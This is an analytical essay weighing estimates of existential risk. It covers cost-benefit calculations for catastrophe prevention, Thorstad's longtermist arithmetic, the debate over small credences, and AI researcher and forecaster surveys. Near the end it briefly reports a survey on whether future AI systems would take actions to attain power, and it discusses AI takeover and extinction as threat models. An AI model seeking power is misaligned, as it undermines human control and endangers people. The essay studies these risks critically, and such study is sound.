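Shulman and Thornley (2024) made a detailed calculation for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, counting only American lives. Carl Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley was a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute. They wrote the chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, which Thorstad co-edited.

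They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take the risks from Ord: 10% over the next hundred years for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The last figure is much higher than the one in 1,000 in Ord's table, because humanity could recover from most nuclear wars. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

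1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 1.85% per decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. Shulman and Thornley say this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a set of precautions, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. The items add up to about $320 billion over ten years, and they allow for $400 billion. In their cautious version, the precautions reduce the risk of a catastrophe that decade by 0.1 percentage points, and the calculation runs as follows:

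- The reduction saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year brings this down to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

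The benefits exceed the costs even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge they don't have room to defend it fully. They ask the reader to imagine many possible versions of our world, and say it is plausible that in at least one in 1,000 of them the precautions would prevent a catastrophe that decade. This explains what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points means, but it isn't evidence that the precautions would achieve it.

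The assumption also becomes harder to believe as the risk falls. If the risk is 1.85% per decade, the precautions need to prevent about one catastrophe in 18 to reduce it by 0.1 points. If the risk is ten times lower, they need to prevent more than half. Shulman and Thornley say their estimates needn't be perfectly accurate, and that it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value. Their argument leaves a lot of room for error, though the size of the risk still matters. On their more favourable assumptions, the precautions would pay for themselves even if the risk were 20 times lower, or about 0.9% per century, provided they prevented the same share of catastrophes.

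A government can justify some of the spending without any of Ord's figures. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If precautions reduced the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, they would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, or with a chance of about 1% a year, so the precautions would have to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction. This is the most secure part of Shulman and Thornley's case because it relies on a pandemic that has happened. It therefore doesn't support an estimate of one in 30 for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics.

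The whole package looks worse to a donor who can spend money anywhere. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. A cut of 0.5 points lowers the cost to $16,000 per life, still about three times GiveWell's figure for malaria nets. But the package includes some expensive items, and its best parts could save lives for much less than the average.

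Counting only present people also makes extinction less different from other large catastrophes. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. For the present generation, the first is almost as bad as the second. Someone who uses this reply should therefore care about nuclear wars that humanity would survive, and care less about refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild, since refuges would save few of the people alive now. Shulman and Thornley agree that refuges don't pass an ordinary cost-benefit test unless citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern for the future.

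### Effectiveness, added risk and forgone benefits

The $10 billion example assumes the programme removes a tenth of the risk. If it removed only a thousandth of a 10% risk, each life saved would cost $12,200, the same as when it removes a tenth of a 0.1% risk. A critic can therefore accept Ord's 10% estimate for AI and still think the money would save more lives elsewhere.

The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, estimated the effect of real spending on AI safety. He started from a guess by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in effective altruism, that an extra $100 million a year could reduce the risk from AI by 1%. He assumed that this meant 1% of Ord's 10% estimate, and that the spending would have to last 30 years. On those assumptions, $3 billion would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $375 each, compared with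 GiveWell's figure of $4,500 for health charities.

Lifland called these estimates rough and warned that they could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. One commenter thought spending after the first billion dollars might be 10 to 100 times less effective, which would raise the cost to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom Lifland quoted, believed the available AI projects would reduce the risk by much less than the 80,000 Hours guess implied. Neither man disputed that the risk was high.

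Another commenter pointed out that many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. Estimates that multiply the whole century's risk by today's population therefore overstate the benefit to people alive now. Shulman and Thornley largely avoid this problem by looking only ten years ahead.

Critics also doubt that the programme would leave other risks unchanged. Cowen thinks that China may build the most advanced AI if the United States waits, and that AI could help people deal with other existential risks. Lifland himself said it was unclear whether past work on AI risk, apart from recruiting and training people, had done more good than harm.

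Suppose the programme has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of increasing it by a tenth. The expected reduction is only 2% of the risk, and at a 10% risk the cost per life saved rises from $122 to about $610. If the two chances were equal, the programme would save nobody in expectation, however high the risk was. If the programme were more likely to increase the risk than reduce it, a higher estimate of the risk would be a stronger reason to cancel it. Defenders therefore need some evidence about the direction of the effect, which they can't get from the size of the danger.

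The reply is most persuasive for precautions that require little sacrifice beyond money. Cowen supports research on making AI safe and has funded some of it, so he could accept a programme of that kind, but he objects to halting or slowing AI. In an interview he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also argued that worried people are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of an uncertain danger. The cost per life saved does not include any loss of freedom.

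In a comment on Alexander's 2022 post, MacAskill warned that appealing only to the interests of people alive now might lead some of them to support faster AI development. If AI goes well, it could bring them enormous benefits, and someone who gives no weight to future generations might consider a small risk of extinction worth taking.

Forgone benefits can reverse the result in the $10 billion example. Suppose the programme also delays AI research that would have led to new medicines, and the delay causes a million deaths. At a 10% risk, the programme saves 82 million lives in expectation, so it is still clearly worthwhile. At 0.1%, it saves 820,000 expected lives, fewer than the million lost to the delay.

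## Small chances of an enormous future

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. If we count only present people, a programme against extinction can do less good for the money than mosquito nets when the risk is one in 600. Many longtermists think that if we also count future people, the programme does more good than the nets at almost any level of risk.

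The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential example in 2013. Suppose humanity stays on Earth, at a population of one billion, for another billion years. If people live for a hundred years on average, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation:

10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>

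Longtermists don't need to be confident that the future will be so long. Their argument is:

- If humanity survives this century, the future might contain an enormous number of good lives.
- We should give that possibility at least a small credence, such as 1%.
- An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of an enormous benefit is still worth an enormous amount.
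- Reducing the risk of extinction this century is therefore extremely valuable, even if the future will probably be short.

None of these steps uses Ord's estimate of one in six, so a longtermist could concede that it is a hundred times too high and still make this argument.

### Thorstad's three corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that extra happy lives make the world better and that we should maximise expected value, but he objects to the arithmetic. His models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction.

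He begins with the difference between the risk in one century and the cumulative risk over a long period. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is:

(1 − r)<sup>N</sup>

A billion years is ten million centuries. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity needs an existential risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad prints 1.6). If the risk is now about 20% per century, it would have to fall to roughly a hundred-thousandth of that and stay there. So Bostrom's tiny reduction in cumulative risk can require a huge reduction in the risk in each century, and people today have little control over the millionth century.

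This correction assumes that the danger continues after this century. If all the risk fell in this century, cutting it by 10<sup>−8</sup> would raise the chance of lasting the full billion years by the same amount, and Bostrom's calculation would be right.

Thorstad's next correction is for background risk, meaning all the dangers that a programme leaves alone. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, as though anyone saved from a plague were safe from everything else. Thorstad adds a constant total risk of r per century, of which b is biological. If the programme works only in this century, it adds this many expected years of life:

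10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01b ÷ r

Here 10<sup>12</sup> is the number of years that ten billion people live in a century. One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods put the biological risk between about one in 20,000 and one in 7,000 per century, and gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. Thorstad's corrections change that a great deal:

| Where the programme lowers biological risk | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
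|---|---|---|
| In every century | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| In this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

He compares these with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities.

The highest costs per year of life come from combining a very high total risk with a very low biological risk, and few longtermists believe in both. Ord's estimate of one in six for total risk includes one in 30 for engineered pandemics. With those two estimates, a programme that works only in this century adds two billion expected years of life at $125 each, close to Thorstad's benchmark.

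The last correction concerns population. Greaves and MacAskill estimate 10<sup>36</sup> future lives for a settled Milky Way. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century, the expected number is about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Low birth rates could make it far smaller. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that such projections may be wrong, and that digital minds designed to multiply could fill space much more fully than humans would.

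He makes a similar point about a very optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts settling the stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a million dollars does more good preventing extinction than improving global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers take a thousand years to fill a planet before they move five light years to the next one. The threshold then drops to about 0.145%. His own estimate of one in 600, or about 0.167%, is below Tarsney's threshold but slightly above Thorstad's. If that risk held in every century, preventing extinction would be the better use of the money only in Tarsney's version.

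### The time of perils

Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) shows that high estimates of risk can weaken the case for reducing it. It uses a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk. In this model, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. A higher risk makes a catastrophe more likely now, but it also shortens the future we can expect if we avoid one, and the two effects cancel exactly. A reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) quotes Thorstad as saying that we should still take the threats seriously.

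A longtermist who thinks the risk is high can avoid this result by accepting the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that new technology lets a civilisation destroy itself before it has learned how to control the danger. Civilisations that survive this period may last a very long time.

Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the perils, and we cut it by a tenth in this century alone. Thorstad calculates the benefit in extra centuries of human life:

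| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The benefit is large only if the perils end soon and the world is very safe afterwards. Thorstad therefore thinks that anyone who uses the hypothesis to support an astronomical value needs its ambitious version, in which risk falls at least 10,000-fold within a few centuries and then stays low for a million years or more.

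In the 2022 paper he examined three reasons to expect this. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad answers that several countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so if their governments cared equally about everyone on Earth, their reasons to prevent extinction would grow at most twentyfold, far less than the hypothesis requires. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord attributes very little of the risk to natural hazards, and Thorstad doubts that distance would protect us from hostile AI.

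Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they gain less from buying more things and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In the model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, while people who hold high estimates mostly blame new technology. Technology meant for safety can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. And each country may spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

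These are good reasons to doubt the arguments he considers. But in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the perils, perhaps by putting one system in charge of managing every other danger. He says this is too difficult to settle in one paper. His critics rely heavily on that possibility, so the paper leaves their main argument unanswered.

### A small credence in a safe future

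In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that we should work out an action's value on every model we take seriously, not just the most plausible one, and average the results, weighted by our credence in each model. If one credible model implies extremely high stakes, a 1% credence in it can make the expected stakes high, whatever the other models imply.

Two simple models show how this works. In both, humanity faces a 10% risk this century, and we can raise our chance of surviving it by one percentage point:

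- In the constant-risk model, the risk stays at 10% in every later century. Humanity can then expect to live through about ten centuries if it survives this one, counting this one. One extra percentage point is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 centuries.
- In the safe-future model, the risk vanishes after this century and humanity lasts ten million centuries. One extra percentage point is worth 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 centuries.

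The average depends almost entirely on the credence we give the safe future:

| Credence in the safe future | Expected centuries added |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1% | about 1,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 |

At a probability of one in a million, each model contributes 0.1 centuries. At higher probabilities, most of the expected value comes from the safe future, even though we think that future is very unlikely.

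The same calculation shows that this argument favours a programme to reduce risk on both Ord's and Thorstad's estimates, so it gives no reason to prefer Ord's. Suppose we give the safe future a 1% credence and the programme removes a tenth of this century's risk. The programme then adds about 1,670 expected centuries at Ord's one in six and about 17 at Thorstad's one in 600. Both are far more than the 0.1 centuries under the constant-risk model.

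The calculation also assumes that avoiding a catastrophe this century secures the later centuries. One commenter objected that a programme might only postpone extinction. If the same dangerous technology remained available and killed everyone a year later, the programme would have delayed extinction by only a year. A vast future could be plausible and still be very hard to make more likely. Chappell answered that his high estimate comes from the scenarios in which survival this century does secure the future, and that he finds those scenarios credible.

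Futures between the two models also matter. A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* objected that giving a vast future 10% credence requires giving extinction in some later century an absurdly low probability. The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that the expected future is infinite even if the risk falls only in proportion to the number of centuries survived.

Such a future can still be quite short. If the risk in century N is 1/(N + 9), it is 10% now, 5% in the eleventh century and 1% in the 91st. Over ten million centuries, one extra percentage point of survival this century is worth only about 1.4 centuries. If the risk is instead 1/(2N + 8), it is also 10% now, but it reaches 5% in the sixth century and 1% in the 46th, and the same percentage point is worth about 145 centuries. So a longtermist can get a fairly large value from a gradual decline in risk, but that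 value depends heavily on how fast the risk declines.

### Evidence for a falling risk

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended longtermism with a similar argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach near-zero risk, and a 10% chance that, if we avert one catastrophe, nothing else kills us before we get there. Together these reduce the value of averting the catastrophe by a factor of 100. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the value would still be enormous. If we give a 0.01% credence to a future of 10<sup>52</sup> people, the expected number is 10<sup>48</sup>, and lowering the risk by even one part in 10<sup>20</sup> saves an expected 10<sup>28</sup> lives. If humanity has only a 1% chance of trying to create as many happy people as it can, the value falls by another factor of 100.

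Bentham's Bulldog adds that a civilisation might create enormous value even if it lasted only 10,000 years, perhaps by running huge numbers of happy digital minds. This argument would not depend on the time of perils hypothesis, but it would still require a very large population.

Most of these probabilities have little support, which weakens the argument. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that advanced AI could nearly eliminate the risk of extinction but doesn't explain in detail how, and the 0.01% is only an example. The blogger also says that there is some chance of creating infinite value, which would make the expected value infinite. One reader pointed out that if one action has infinite expected value, so does every other, because each leaves some chance of the same outcome. We could then no longer use the calculation to choose between actions.

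*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives better reasons to expect the risk to fall. It distinguishes dangers that last as long as we are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a transition. Superintelligent AI might kill us when we first build it, but if it doesn't, much of that danger may be over. Other dangers may not exist. If superintelligent AI is impossible, it is impossible in every century, so it would be a mistake to treat each century as a new chance for it to kill us.

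The post also explains why uncertainty about a constant risk makes long survival more likely than it seems. A review of climate economics led by Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the risk was at least ten times lower. At 0.01% per year, the chance of lasting that long is about 37%. If we find the two estimates equally credible, the chance is about 18%. Averaging the two rates first would give only about 0.4%. It is right to average the survival chances instead, because humanity will mostly survive in the cases where the risk was low all along.

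On this basis the post suggests a credence of 5 to 10% that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the writer replied that it was a subjective judgement. The distinction between continuing and passing dangers supports a credence well above 10<sup>−100</sup>, but it doesn't establish whether 5% is right, especially since the writer admits that some risk from AI might persist after the change.

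Another forum commenter, who said they knew Thorstad well, claimed that every important argument in his papers against longtermism had been refuted before he wrote it. Their example was from a different paper, about how many decisions longtermism applies to. Greaves and MacAskill had already argued that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more good in the long term than the best health charity does in the short term. If so, anyone deciding where to donate a dollar always has an option whose main benefits are in the far future.

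Thorstad accepted that an early asteroid survey had been a good investment for longtermists, but considered it a special case. Other commenters noted that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, and the effects of that work are much harder to predict. One also pointed out that if AI may soon end humanity, detecting asteroids protects a shorter future. The survey may refute a claim about how many decisions longtermism covers, but it doesn't rebut the corrections for background risk and population or show that estimates of AI risk are accurate.

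### The nontrivial probability gambit

In December 2025, Thorstad coined the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for a reply longtermists often give him. When he argues that a claim is implausible and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it, they answer that it still deserves a small but significant probability, which is all they need. Thorstad wants them to give evidence for that probability, since he thinks detailed claims about the far future should start with a very low probability.

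He objects that small chances of enormous stakes can be used to argue for opposite conclusions. In Pascal's wager, a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. But a small chance that there is a god who punishes believers would be a reason not to believe. Similarly, if humanity survives, a dictator might torture everyone for millions of years. To compare this future with the time of perils, we have to argue about which is more probable.

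In the two-model example, suppose we give a 1% credence to the safe future and a 0.5% credence to an equally long future that is as bad as the safe one is good. The expected benefit of our extra percentage point falls from about 1,000 centuries to about 500. The bad future would have to be about as probable as the good one to cancel the benefit entirely. Chappell makes an exception in his original argument for high stakes that cancel out.

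He finds Thorstad's invented futures much less credible than the time of perils, and another commenter gave a good reason for the difference. People generally want to avoid disasters, and may keep wanting this for millions of years, so they have a motive to make the world safer. Hardly anyone wants the futures Thorstad made up. This supports some credence in a lasting fall in risk, though people can fail to achieve the safety they want.

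Thorstad also warns that each appeal to a small probability reduces the expected value. A 1% chance divides it by 100, so a longtermist who assigns 1% each to the time of perils, a vast population and a disputed moral theory has divided it by a million. Whether the argument still works depends on the starting number. Ten such appeals divide the value by 10<sup>20</sup>, which would reduce Bentham's Bulldog's 10<sup>52</sup> lives to 10<sup>32</sup> and Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> to one ten-thousandth of a life.

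Lower probabilities can matter more to people who think we should ignore extremely small chances altogether. The mathematicians Condorcet and Borel suggested ignoring chances of around one in 100,000 and one in a million respectively, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed a threshold of 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. Greaves and MacAskill argue that longtermists don't need to rely on chances that small, because a billion dollars of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. But multiplying that by 1% for one further doubtful claim gives one in ten million, already below Borel's threshold. Six such claims bring it to 10<sup>−17</sup>, below Monton's.

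We can multiply in this way only if each 1% is conditional on the earlier claims being true. Otherwise we may count the same doubt several times. For example, an AI that ended every other danger might also make a vast population possible, so someone who gave each a 1% chance might give both together nearly 1%. It also isn't obvious that doubts about a moral theory should count towards the threshold, since they aren't doubts about whether the catastrophe will be averted. Thorstad is right that longtermists should consider their concessions together, but the combined effect may be smaller than he suggests.

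### What Thorstad and Chappell wrote

Thorstad used Chappell's post as one of his main examples of the gambit. He said that its primary move was to "assign nontrivial probabilities without substantial new evidence". Chappell protested that his point was about model uncertainty and that the 1% was only an illustration. He thought Thorstad was wrong to calculate the stakes from the most plausible model alone. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already understand uncertainty, so he saw no need to explain it.

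In the abstract of his 2022 paper, Thorstad wrote that the time of perils hypothesis "is probably false" and concluded that high estimates of risk "may tell against the overwhelming importance" of reducing it. Chappell is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the hypothesis being probably false, because a hypothesis that is 99% likely to be false can still account for most of an action's expected value.

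Thorstad's own figures illustrate this. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. A 1% credence in that future contributes 1.6 centuries, compared with about 0.1 from a future in which the risk stays at 20%, so the unlikely model provides most of the value. But 1.6 centuries is not astronomical, so the 1% supports Chappell's conclusion only if the safe future is much longer or more populous than in this example.

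Thorstad's "may" leaves room for doubt, and he changed the abstract before publication. The journal version, *High risk, low reward*, says that the hypothesis is "not well supported" and that existential risk mitigation may be valuable, "but perhaps not astronomically so". This is more careful, though he still doesn't say how low our credence should be. Other readers have also taken him to infer "not very valuable" from "unlikely". Harris's *Summary* (2023), written for the Global Priorities Institute, says the hypothesis seems unlikely, and that reducing existential risk is therefore probably not overwhelmingly valuable.

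Thorstad's description of Chappell's post is less accurate. Chappell wrote that "some non-negligible credence would suffice", which is a claim about what follows if the hypothesis deserves such a credence. He added in a note that people are "perfectly entitled to assign vanishingly low credence" to claims when they sincerely think it warranted. His main argument, as he says, was about how to combine models.

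He did go further in places, writing that we can attribute "vastly positive expected value" to many longtermist projects and that he found the scenarios behind them much more credible than the threats and promises of a stranger who demands money in return for an astronomical reward. Thorstad can fairly ask for evidence here, because a method for averaging models doesn't determine how much credence each one deserves. In the later exchange, Chappell pointed to Carl Shulman's argument for lasting safety if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

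## How much weight expert concern carries

When two people can't agree on how much credence a claim deserves, they can ask someone who knows the subject better. Defenders of high estimates often do this for AI. They say that critics who call the evidence weak are ignoring how many of the people who study or build AI are worried. The reply has three premises:

- Many experts assign a substantial probability to an existential catastrophe from AI.
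- Their expertise covers this question.
- They formed their views independently enough for each view to add evidence.

This reply answers the charge directly, because if its premises hold, the evidence for the published figures is stronger than the critics claim. The best data concern AI, so the reply gives little support to Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics.

### Surveys of AI researchers

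AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, for which the group contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, the group contacted about 20,000 people and 2,778 answered.

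Respondents estimated the danger twice. First they assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later they estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some answered with no time limit, some answered for the next 100 years, and others estimated only the chance that it would happen because humans could not control advanced AI.

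*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey that a separate team ran in 2019. AI Impacts ran its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio.

| Survey | Researchers in the sample | Response rate | Outcome | Median estimate |
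|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Extremely bad | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | Extremely bad | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |

The last three medians are for the version with no time limit. The mean for that version in 2023 was 16.2%, about three times the median, because some researchers gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. A writer can therefore truthfully report that AI researchers put the risk at either 5% or 16%. Ord's estimate of one in ten lies between the two.

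The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinions changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half answer 10% or higher. Across all three versions of the question, that share rose only from about 47% to 51%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so a small change in who answered could have produced the shift.

Researchers look less worried in some other surveys, partly because those surveys asked a different question. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher could have a different main concern and still put the risk at 10%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of the computational linguists surveyed thought it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out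 nuclear war.

Other results are less relevant than they sound because they include harms far smaller than an existential catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered questions over three rounds and gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause that much financial damage.

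The premise that many experts assign a substantial probability to extremely bad outcomes is fairly well supported. In a 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance. A 5% chance is 30 times Thorstad's figure for all hazards combined.

### Wording and non-response

The answers depend on the wording in ways that are hard to justify. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the risk from loss of control can't be higher than the risk from AI in general. Yet the median in 2023 was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general. Different people answered the two versions, and again only a few more of them had to answer 10% or higher to double the median.

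The means differ more. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes, but 16.2% when they considered extinction or disempowerment alone. The first figure should, if anything, be higher than the second, because those respondents assumed that very powerful AI would arrive. Having to assign probabilities to good and neutral outcomes as well probably made the bad one look less likely.

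Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, discusses a more extreme case in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In a study by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues, some people first read examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than the estimates of people who didn't see the examples.

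Grace doubts that respondents who answer 5% think the risk is tiny. Someone who put the risk at one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave 10% or more. She also knows of only one study that has found the effect. These are good points, but the size of the effect suggests that some people have no settled number in mind and take one from the format of the question.

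Another worry is that most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted never replied, and worried ones may have been keener to take part. Grace gives several reasons to think this made little difference:

- The invitation in 2023 described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- About 95% of those who began the survey reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction.
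- Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample.
- People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to answer than average, and those who did answer gave higher estimates of the risk. Their absence would make the overall figures too low.

The exact median is still sensitive to who answered. If 58% of the 15% who answered gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and fewer than about 49% of the others would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. That is a modest difference between the two groups. Only a much larger one would bring the median down to one in 600.

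Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of such machines. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this". These respondents also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so the overall result can't be due to people with a strong prior interest in the danger.

### Does building AI make someone an expert on its risks?

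The same finding counts against the premise that the researchers' expertise covers the question. If researchers who have barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, the 5% doesn't seem to come from expert reflection. Those who had thought a lot about it gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This slightly supports high figures, though some of them may have studied the risk because it already worried them.

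Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The respondents' predictions about AI are hard to reconcile. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not expect the same for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. When asked how many years it would take for the chance of such machines to reach 50%, respondents answered 17 on average, but when they gave probabilities for fixed years, their answers implied 34 years.

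Researchers who estimate the chance of a catastrophe also have to judge matters outside their field, such as how governments would react or whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that such a virus would more likely fail than work. He compares making one to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced part ruins the whole. His expertise is unusually relevant, but his objection covers only one route to catastrophe, and people could lose control of their future without a plague.

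AI researchers should be better at judging how AI systems will behave. In 2023, AI Impacts described 11 traits to them and asked how likely each was to appear in at least some of the most advanced systems in 2043. The median respondent gave every trait at least an even chance except taking actions to attain power, a central step in Carlsmith's argument, though the researchers did not dismiss that possibility.

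Even distinguished experts can lack a method for estimating the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia) reports the interview, in which he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". His opinion is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but he doesn't claim that his expertise supports 10% over 2%.

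### The forecasting tournament

If AI researchers lack skill at forecasting, one alternative is to ask superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought some of them together with experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over five months, the 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces the results.

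For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 6% among domain experts and 1% among superforecasters. Grace and colleagues give the medians for extinction caused by AI:

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
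| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' interval is wide because the group was small. Their median is about a third of Ord's estimate of one in ten, but Ord's estimate also includes catastrophes that people survive.

Critics often prefer the superforecasters' estimates, but even these are higher than Thorstad's. He puts the risk from all causes at one in 600. The superforecasters put it at 1%, which is six times as high and a level he himself calls frightening. Their estimate for AI alone is more than twice his total.

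Scott Alexander reports in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that discussion didn't bring the two groups together, though the organisers had hoped it would. People who still disagree this much after hearing the same arguments for months probably started with very different priors, like Ord and Thorstad.

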